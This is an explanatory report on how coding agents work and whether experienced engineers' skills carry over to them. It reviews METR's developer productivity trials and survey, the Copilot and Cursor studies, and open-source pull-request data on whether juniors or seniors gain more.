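# Do experienced software engineers' skills carry over to working with AI coding agents, and where do the agents fail on unfamiliar work?

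## How coding agents work and which skills are in question

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that carries out software tasks with little step-by-step help from a person. Its core is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, lets it read files, edit code, run commands and receive the results.

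Until a few years ago, engineers wrote nearly all code themselves, and doing so taught them how to find faults, how to structure large systems, and what their customers needed. Agents now write much of the code. Which of those skills still help depends on what the agent does well and what it leaves to the person directing it.

### From autocomplete to agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) dates the breakthrough in code-writing LLMs to 2021. The first products were autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot, which appeared as a preview that year and suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Chat assistants followed from late 2022. A programmer could describe a problem and get a whole function back, but had to paste it into the project, run it, and copy any error message back into the chat. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen,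 2026) calls both kinds of tool copilots, because developers still directed the work and fitted the output together.

Coding agents removed the need to paste code by hand. Simon Willison, a software engineer with 25 years of experience who blogs about these tools, explains in *What is agentic engineering?* that an agent's defining ability is running code, because a model that can execute what it has written can also correct it. Claude Code came out in February 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June (Willison, 2025, *Vibe engineering*). Also in February, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for prompting a model without looking at the code.

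Willison places the next turning point in November 2025, when, he writes in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026), the models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made agents dependable enough for engineers to use every day. A year later Felder and colleagues cited more than 450,000 pull requests by agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which a reviewer merges or rejects. A finding about "AI tools" is therefore hard to interpret without its date, because in early 2025 the phrase covered autocomplete, chat and the first rough agents.

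### How a model learns from code

LLMs process text as tokens, which are fragments of words represented as whole numbers. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens of code produces a network that reproduces syntax, common libraries and the usual solutions to common problems.

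According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained the model on GitHub code in 370 programming languages. This included about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories, to expose the model to dependencies between files. The code was collected up to the end of September 2025.

After training on text, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that code suits this method well because compilers and tests supply the score automatically. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe one scoring rule in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. The reward is the fraction of hidden tests for the requested behaviour that pass, but it drops to zero if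 any test of existing behaviour fails. For example, an attempt that passes 3 of 12 hidden tests scores 0.25, but even one that passes all 12 scores zero if it breaks an existing feature.

The tasks that coding agents practice on cover a narrower range of material than the text they read during training. The Qwen Team built about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages by planting bugs in working code, and drew a separate collection from real pull requests. *CodeMidas* (2026) presents 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases in 23 languages.

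This text and these tasks make up the model's training distribution. Researchers call work unlike them out-of-distribution, which is a matter of degree. A rare programming language may be among the 370 in the training text but absent from the practice tasks. A company's private codebase and a library released after the collection date appear in neither. On such work, the model's most probable next token may still follow the common pattern where the local rule differs, and the result can look ordinary but be wrong.

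### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose that an online shop delivers free of charge from €50. A customer's basket comes to exactly €50, and the shop bills delivery anyway. A developer adds a test for this case, watches it fail, and asks an agent to fix it. The run might go like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its own standing instructions, a list of available tools, the project's notes and the developer's request.
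2. The model's output is a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and appends the result: expected delivery charge €0, actual charge €4.95.
3. The model requests a search for "delivery" and then the contents of the file that turns up. One line reads `if basket > 50: delivery = 0`.
4. The model produces an edit that changes `>` to `>=`.
5. The harness runs the tests again. The new test passes, but an old one now fails: a €50 basket with a €5 voucher is supposed to pay for delivery.
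6. With this error in the prompt, the model produces a further edit, which subtracts the voucher before comparing with 50. Every test passes, and the model writes a closing message.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the cycle continues as long as the model's output contains a tool request, which the harness carries out before querying the model again. When the output is a plain message, the cycle ends and control returns to the user.

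The repair has a side effect. A €54 basket with a €5 voucher used to ship free because €54 is above the €50 threshold, but the customer now pays for shipping because the total after the voucher is €49. No test covers this case, and nothing in the code shows whether the shop wants the change.

A developer could have caught this at any of the four points that Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish. Before the task, the developer can write the voucher rule into the project's notes, which the harness loads at the start of every session. During joint planning, the agent reads the code and proposes changes without making them, and the developer can question the proposal. During the run, the developer can refuse permission for an edit. In Claude Code, they can also press Escape and type a correction, according to Anthropic's documentation. After the run, the developer can review the changed lines.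 *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) documents that some developers hand part of this review to other agents and look only at what remains.

### The context window

The model retains none of the shop's code between steps. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that LLMs are stateless, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation with each query, including every file and error message added so far. The context window limits how much it can send. Bolin defines this window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one query, counting input and output together.

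Qwen3-Coder-Next has a context window of 262,144 tokens. A codebase of a million lines, at roughly ten tokens a line, would fill it about forty times. An agent therefore works from a selection of the code, and it can fail because the selection lacks a file it needs. If the voucher rule is in a billing module that the search missed, the model has no access to it. When the window fills during a long run, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. Performance can also fall as the text grows, well before it reaches the limit.

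These failures call for different remedies. Users can't change what an agent's model was trained on, but they can add a missing document to the context window if they know it exists and matters. Some requirements aren't written down anywhere. One developer told Felder and colleagues about constraints that existed only "in someone's head".

### What "experience" can mean

People who say that experience helps with agents often have different things in mind. The shop's bug separates them.

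Fluency is skill at writing code: remembering that the language writes "at least" as `>=`, and producing a correct line quickly. Fundamentals are programming knowledge that applies across languages, such as data structures, system design, testing and debugging. A developer with good fundamentals sees that the last edit changed how the code treats every basket with a voucher, and tests one worth €54. Domain expertise is an understanding of the problem the software must solve. The person who runs the shop knows at once what a customer with a €54 basket and a voucher should pay, but may not be able to read the line of code that decides it.

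A person can be strong in one of these skills and a beginner in another. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives two examples: a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language, and an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a Python script must enforce. The engineer has more years of programming, but the accountant knows more about the task at hand.

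A skill transfers if it still improves results when an agent writes the code. That is different from how much a person gains from using the agent. In an invented example, a senior developer finishes 10 tasks a week without an agent and 12 with one, while a beginner goes from 4 to 9. The senior's skill has transferred, because the senior still finishes more tasks than the beginner. But the beginner has gained more, 5 tasks against 2, and the gap between them has halved from 6 tasks to 3. So a study that finds small gains for experts does not show that their expertise has stopped mattering, and experts can do best in a study without having gained the most from the agent.

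### Three views

Willison wrote in October 2025 that "AI tools amplify existing expertise", and he listed habits that help when working with agents, including automated testing, planning, documentation, version control and code review. Most of these are fundamentals in the sense above. The shop example shows why they might matter, since the old voucher test stopped the first edit, which a team without such a test would have shipped. In January 2026, Willison (2026) extended the claim to people whose coding experience was a few years out of date, especially if they had managed others. *Two Beliefs About Coding Agents* (2026) also says that "coding agents amplify existing skills."

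Willison's estimate of how much checking the expert must do has fallen considerably. In a description that Willison (2025) posted in June, the skilled person almost always finds the agent's result unsatisfactory and has to prompt again, and the agent is "useless" without that person. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, posted in May, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even of production code, but he still called agents "amplifiers of existing experience".

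Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, considers knowledge of the problem much more important than coding skill. In *Management as AI superpower*, a January 2026 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he describes a four-day class at the University of Pennsylvania in which students, few of whom had ever coded, built working prototypes with agents. He attributes their success to practice in scoping problems and recognising bad work in their own fields. The class illustrates his view but is weak evidence for it, because there was no comparison group and a prototype has to meet fewer requirements than software that others must maintain.

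Mollick's reasoning about when to delegate is more useful. Let H be the hours a person would need to do the task alone, O the hours spent instructing the agent and checking its output, and p the chance that the output is good enough. In the simplest case, the agent makes one attempt and the person does the task manually if it fails. Delegation then saves time when p × H is larger than O. Delegating a ten-hour task with one hour of overhead saves time if p is above 10%, while a one-hour task with half an hour of overhead requires p above 50%. According to Mollick, expertise raises p and lowers O. But fluency also lowers H, so a fast programmer has less time to save.

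Both sides think that management experience carries over, so the disagreement with Willison is about whether someone without fundamentals can tell when software that runs is giving wrong results. The shop's owner would recognise a wrong bill, but might not think to test the basket of items that produces one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects any human advantage to shrink as models improve. His premise, set out in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that AI's abilities have risen steadily even as public opinion has swung. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei cites chess as a precedent, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* (2026). For a time, a human checking a machine's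 moves could beat a human or machine playing alone, but eventually the human's help was no longer needed. He thinks the same phase in software may be "very brief".

He also forecast in January 2026 that AI could do most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*. The creator of Claude Code told Fortune (2026) that the job title could disappear by the end of the year. Both men work for the company that sells the tool. The title is still in use in December 2026, though a job title is a poor measure of how much engineers and AI each contribute. The chess comparison also has a weakness, because chess has complete rules and a clear winner, whereas the shop's owner may never have told anyone the voucher rule. A better model might generate a question about the rule, but somebody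 would still have to answer it.

### Measuring the effect

Comparing people who use agents with people who do not gives only weak evidence of the agents' effect, because keen users may have been better programmers from the start or may pick tasks that suit the tool. Two research designs try to remove this distortion, which is called a selection effect.

A randomised controlled trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether a developer may use AI on a task. With enough tasks, the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the tool. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used this method in its first trial and found that experienced open-source developers in early 2025 worked more slowly with AI than without it.

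When researchers can't randomly assign who uses an agent, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If one team's merged pull requests rise from 20 to 30 per month after it adopts an agent, while a team without one goes from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is (30 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 6 pull requests per month. The estimate is sound only if both teams' numbers would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

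The effect of skill is harder to study than the effect of the tool because researchers can randomly assign agents but not years of debugging experience. Selection effects can therefore still skew a comparison of senior and junior developers, even within a randomised trial.

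## The METR trials of experienced open-source developers

METR avoided part of this problem by randomising tasks instead of people. In both of its trials, each developer did some tasks with AI and others without, so the results largely compare developers with themselves. The trials measure how much AI tools help people who are already experts. Neither trial included a comparison group of beginners, so they don't show whether an expert with an agent outperforms a beginner with one.

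### The first trial, February to June 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Most had been software engineers for more than a decade. On average, they had worked on their project's repository for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The repositories were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

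Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests from the project, splitting any that seemed likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. If not, all generative AI was off limits, including autocomplete. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded their own time on each, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

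Defining the tasks before random assignment improved on earlier field studies, which had measured output by counting lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it may write longer code or lead developers to split one change into several.

The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had just come out.

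Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. The 34 economists METR surveyed predicted time savings of 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

The 19% is an adjusted figure. In the raw averages, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder: the developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for these tasks, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

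log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β compares tasks with the same forecast, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. A β of about 0.174 gives the 19%.

The slowdown persisted when the researchers measured it in other ways. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, it was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' own timekeeping. About one task in nine had not been through review by the end of the trial, but the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions about how long those reviews would take. Developers used AI in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, which is too few to matter much.

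The interval is strong evidence against the 20% time saving that the developers believed AI gave them. It is weaker evidence that AI slowed them down, because its lower end is a slowdown of only 2%, and a method that also accounts for random variation in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval. Results also varied by developer, and about a quarter were estimated to be faster with AI.

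The developers wrongly predicted that AI would save them time on average, but they were fairly good at ranking tasks by how useful it would be. On tasks where they had expected AI to save at least a third of their time, they were no slower with it. The less time they expected to save, the more it slowed them down.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence on the other ten. They warned that a trial of this size can't test so many explanations separately.

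Of the five, familiarity with the work matters most to whether skills carry over, and there is some data on it. During the second half of the trial, developers rated each task before the coin flip for how much of that type of work they had done. AI slowed them more on the types of task they knew well, and also on tasks they could do from memory. The researchers call this "moderate evidence". The developers' comments are consistent with it. One, who was working with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that on code they maintained themselves, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

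Mollick's rule for delegation suggests why. A developer who has worked on the same code for five years needs little time to do a task alone. On this reading, the experts' knowledge made them fast with or without AI, so the tool could save them little time. The trial can't confirm this directly, because nobody unfamiliar with the code attempted the same tasks.

There is also fairly solid evidence that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and starting again by hand. In the recordings of AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the output and another 4% waiting for it. On a task lasting 119 minutes,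 that comes to about 15 minutes. But they also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, so those 15 minutes don't directly account for the 19 extra minutes.

The evidence that repository size contributed to the slowdown is weaker. Developers complained that the AI made strange edits in unrelated parts of large projects, and Becker and colleagues point out that earlier trials, in which programmers built small programs from scratch, had found large time savings. In one of those, programmers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript 56% faster with AI. But those trials differed in their participants and models as well as in program size, and a basic web server resembles code that appears many times in models' training data.

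Only interviews support the explanation that the model lacked unwritten project knowledge. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no information about. This is the same kind of gap as the online shop's voucher rule. The explanation is plausible, but METR did not measure how often such gaps occurred or how much time developers lost to them. It is also hard to separate from the explanations based on familiarity and project size, since all three apply to someone who has spent five years on a million-line project.

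The fifth explanation, over-optimism, is the best measured. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Their mistaken belief that it was saving them time explains why they kept using it, but not what took the extra time. Some may also have had a good reason to continue, since a few said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

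Prior experience with Cursor seemed to make little difference to the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, and they were slowed about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks also changed the result little. One developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor did appear to be about 25% faster with AI, and the paper raises the possibility that much longer practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and when both developers are included in the group with more than 50 hours, the estimated gain falls to about zero.

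### The follow-up from August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with a larger pool of developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they don't trust them. The data cover 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. Many developers had by then moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

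A minus sign in the results means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes (102 to 139) |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes (62 to 109) |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes (85 to 109) |

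In the follow-up, the estimate for the original group went from 19% slower to 18% faster. The sign is easy to misread, partly because METR's post refers to "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally would be a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research on AI-assisted programming, incorrectly states that the follow-up left the group's estimate "essentially unchanged".

That large change fits the view that agents had become much better during 2025, but the statistics alone don't establish this. Both follow-up intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval overlaps with the first trial's. Only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, so the two estimates also describe different groups.

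The new developers' result is puzzling in light of the first paper. If large, mature repositories were a main cause of the original slowdown, the new developers, who worked on smaller and younger projects, should have gained more than the returning developers. Instead, their estimated gain was smaller. The confidence intervals are so wide that this difference may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that repository size was the main obstacle.

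### Refusals and withheld tasks

METR (2026) considers the follow-up "only very weak evidence" of how much the effect of AI has changed. The main problem is that developers were reluctant to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

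For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. The developer submits the six and withholds the four to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial then measures a saving of 5%, but the true average is (6 × 5% + 4 × 80%) / 10 = 35%. Randomisation doesn't correct this error, because it makes the two conditions comparable only for the tasks that enter the trial.

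The example is only an illustration, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, and the share of tasks withheld may be much smaller. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, but it still concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the true gain.

That argument relies on developers' expectations, which the first trial showed can be wrong by about 40 percentage points. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a great deal, and if those tasks only seemed to suit AI, leaving them out had little effect on the results. In the first trial, however, the slowdown disappeared on the tasks with the most optimistic forecasts, so the withheld tasks probably did offer above-average time savings, though smaller than developers expected.

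The follow-up data show the same pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data METR released and found a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. It varied more between developers than between tasks, and the largest saving was 25% in a model that estimated each developer separately.

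TFD then made a rough adjustment for the missing data. If half the tasks are missing and would have saved 7 percentage points more than those in the sample (the gap between 12% and 5%), the average saving across all tasks is 9.5%, the mean of 6% and 13%. If the missing developers also resemble the one who gained most, the same calculation with 25% and 32% gives 28.5%. The midpoint of these two averages is 19%, compared with TFD's own figure of 20%.

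TFD chose assumptions that favour a large time saving, including the one-hour cutoff, which was chosen after trying several, and warns that the result is not a best guess. The true saving could still be larger, because the adjustment constructs the missing tasks from those in the sample. A task that drops from 20 hours to 2 saves 90%, far more than anything TFD estimated. If developers withheld many tasks like that, reanalysing the remaining ones cannot recover the true average.

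Lower pay made the selection worse, because METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI, but the two changes happened together and their effects can't be separated in the data. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out makes work without AI look faster than it was, and so makes AI look less useful.

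Agents had also made it harder to measure the time spent on each task. A developer who works on something unrelated while an agent runs has no obvious way to divide the time between the two tasks. Both trials recorded time task by task, so they may miss much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An LLM estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of successful work without AI, and METR divided this by the time the person actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio kept at least 2.3 main agents running on average, while everyone else averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. One person's results are weak evidence that running more agents saves more time. The LLM's estimates also typically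 differed from human ones by a factor of two or three, and were usually higher. METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

METR has since been looking for study designs that don't depend on people agreeing to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes one that METR tried out in November 2026, in which everyone does the same task with a randomly assigned model.

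### Speed and value

A survey is cheaper than a trial and doesn't require anyone to give up their AI tools. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more *value* they were producing, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

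The survey's figures are much higher than those from the trials. Working three times as fast saves 67% of the time, whereas the returning developers' 18% saving means working about 1.2 times as fast. Some of the difference may be real, since the survey came later and the tools had improved. Respondents may also have overestimated their gains, as the developers in the first trial did. But a person could accurately report both 3x speed and 2x value, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

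A May 2026 note by METR gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests, which take five. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, so the engineer needs both. The best plan is to spend half the day on each, which yields 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the engineer still spends four hours on each, but the day yields 4 documents and 4 pull requests.

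How much AI has helped depends on which day's work one uses for the comparison:

- The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8. That is 1.67 times as fast.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 without AI. That is 3 times as fast.
- The value of a day's work has gone from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, which is 2.24 times as much.

Suppose an engineer writes four pull requests in a day with AI, and the same work would have taken three times as long by hand. The engineer would never have written four pull requests in a day without AI, so the threefold figure overstates what AI has added. Measuring the time saved on the work the engineer would have done without AI understates the gain, because it ignores the option of doing more of the tasks that AI has sped up. The true gain in value lies between the two. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham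 and Whitfill, 2026) models the general case, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among any number of tasks to get the most value from it.

The ordering depends on people knowing how much time AI saves them on each kind of task, which the developers in the first trial did not know. Someone who wrongly believes that AI makes a task quicker will do too much of that task, and METR accepts that the ordering can then reverse.

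In the extreme case, a person does a task only because AI has made it quick. METR calls this a "Cadillac task" and gives examples such as a researcher who has an agent build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard might have taken days to build by hand, so the agent appears to save a lot of time, but the project didn't need one. For the transcript study, one METR staff member went through eight of their own pull requests and found that they would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

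Even the survey's value figures may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff corrected for the gap they knew the first trial had found between what developers believed and what was measured, though they may also have overcorrected or simply do different work. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

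The sample also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. A quarter of the respondents were software engineers. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value, which might mean that directing an agent is a skill that improves with practice, or equally that people who got little out of the tools stopped using them.

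## Company data: who gains, and where the gain is lost

METR's trials covered only experts, and few of them. Company records cover thousands of developers at every level, so they can help show whether juniors or seniors gain more from AI tools. But they mostly measure code output, such as the number of pull requests, and a company that merges more code has not necessarily finished more software.

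### Autocomplete: larger gains for newer staff

The largest randomised experiments on this question predate agents. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three of them, run at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with a final sample of 4,867 developers. Each company gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. The experiments ran between September 2022 and December 2023, when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool.

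Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would have brought back the selection effect, so the researchers compared everyone offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, then scaled up the difference to account for those who never used it. In Microsoft's first 29 weeks, developers with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests. The published estimates imply that their adoption rate, averaged over those weeks, was about 18 percentage points higher than that of developers without the offer, so the effect per adopter is 3.9% / 0.18, or about 22%. This calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on those who ignored it.

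The main analysis also uses later weeks and gives more weight to those in which adoption differed most. The estimated increase in pull requests is 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only Microsoft's figure is statistically significant by itself, and it has almost two-thirds of the weight in the combined estimate of 26%. The combined estimate's standard error of 10.3 points gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including the very noisy data from that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

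Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels. Developers there with less than the median tenure, which was somewhere between two and four years, increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on whether output is measured in pull requests, commits or builds. Developers with longer tenure increased theirs by 8% to 13%. Developers in junior roles also gained more than those in senior roles.

None of these gaps is statistically significant. For pull requests, newer staff gained 39% and longer-serving staff 13%, but if Copilot helped both groups equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five (p = 0.21). The difference is significant when the comparison includes everyone offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, but newer staff were also more likely to take it up. Longer-serving staff who tried Copilot were more likely to stop using it, which lowers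 their measured gain because Cui and colleagues counted anyone who had ever used the tool as an adopter. Tenure is also a rough measure of skill, since a programmer with 20 years' experience who recently joined Microsoft counts as new.

So less experienced developers probably gain more from AI, but this is not firmly established. It would fit METR's finding that AI slowed developers more on the types of task they knew well.

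### Agents: experienced developers accept more of the code

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when the code editor Cursor added an agent in November 2024. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the data covered 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations. One standard deviation of work experience (6.6 years) was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code, relative to the average, so a rate of 50% would become 53%. The pattern remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With Cursor's autocomplete, however, less experienced developers accepted code more often.

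Experienced developers were also more likely to send the agent a planning message before asking for code, by 1.6 percentage points for each extra standard deviation of experience. Developers who planned first had higher acceptance rates.

In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, suggests three reasons why experienced developers accept the agent's code at a higher rate. They may direct the agent better, be more confident in judging its code and therefore more willing to accept it, or work on tasks with clearer boundaries. Only the first reason would mean that the agent produced better code for them.

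Acceptance is a doubtful measure of success. In the same data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than software engineers did, but they were probably not better at programming with agents. They may have asked for simpler things, or been less able to see what was wrong with the code.

Sarkar also found that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became Cursor's default mode, without a significant change in how often they later reverted them. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that already used Cursor with only 8 that did not, using difference-in-differences. The comparison covers whole organisations, so it doesn't show whether the extra pull requests came from juniors or seniors.

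In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) followed agents' work through to the merge. They collected 9,427 closed pull requests by Claude Code, Copilot, Codex or Cursor from established open-source projects, up to August 2025. They measured a developer's experience within a project as the share of its closed pull requests that the developer had written or reviewed. Roughly the top fifth, 390 developers, counted as core, and the other 1,311 as peripheral. A veteran programmer who is new to a project would therefore count as peripheral.

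Projects merged a larger share of agent-written pull requests from core developers than from peripheral developers. This is weak evidence of skill, because core developers mostly used agents for documentation and tests, while peripheral developers also used them for many bug fixes and new features. Core developers may also find it easier to get their work approved.

The difference in checking is easier to interpret. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge an agent's code without running any continuous integration (CI) checks, which automatically build the program and test each proposed change. Core developers more consistently waited for these checks to pass. In both groups, about 74% of accepted pull requests went in exactly as the agent had written them, so the checks were often the main safeguard.

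### Does the tool explain the reversal?

Juniors seem to gain more from autocomplete, and seniors seem to do better with agents. This may be because the tools work differently. Autocomplete offers code without instructions, and the developer only has to accept or reject it. An agent works from a written request, so someone who can describe the job precisely should get better code. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Sarkar describing a shift from typing code to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents."

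The data on acceptance rates support this explanation fairly well. Sarkar used the same outcome for both of Cursor's tools, and the direction of the difference changed with the tool. The Copilot data are consistent with Sarkar's result for autocomplete. Developers who had been less productive before the experiment accepted 25.9% of suggestions, compared with 24.2% for the more productive, a small but statistically significant difference.

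The output data show no sign that agents have reversed the old pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, covering both autocomplete and agents, and found larger percentage increases in commits among less active developers. Activity isn't the same as experience, since a senior engineer who spends the week in meetings makes few commits. A low starting point also inflates percentages. Going from 2 commits to 4 is a 100% increase, while going from 20 to 26 is only 30%. Still, if agents had reversed the old pattern, one would expect the most active developers to show the largest percentage increases, and they did not.

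| Tool and period | Measure of experience | Outcome | Who comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | Years at Microsoft | Rise in output | Newer staff (not significant) |
| Cursor autocomplete | Years of work | Share of code accepted | Less experienced |
| Cursor agent, from late 2024 | Years of work | Share of code accepted | More experienced |
| Four agents, up to August 2025 | Share of the project's pull requests | Share of pull requests merged | Core developers |
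| Autocomplete and agents, 2022–26 | Earlier activity on GitHub | Rise in commits | Less active |

The Copilot experiments measured how much developers gained from getting the tool. Acceptance and merge rates show differences among developers who all have an agent, so seniors can have higher rates than juniors and still gain less from it.

Some summaries mix success rates with gains. An online guide, *Who the Agent Rewards*, contrasts novices' large gains in earlier studies of chat assistants with Anthropic's finding that novices succeeded in 15% of their agent sessions, against 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. The Anthropic figures don't measure how much either group gained.

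The change of tool therefore probably explains the reversal in acceptance, but the apparent reversal in gains comes largely from comparing different outcomes. A proper test would give agents to randomly chosen juniors and seniors and measure the change in their finished work, but none of these studies did that.

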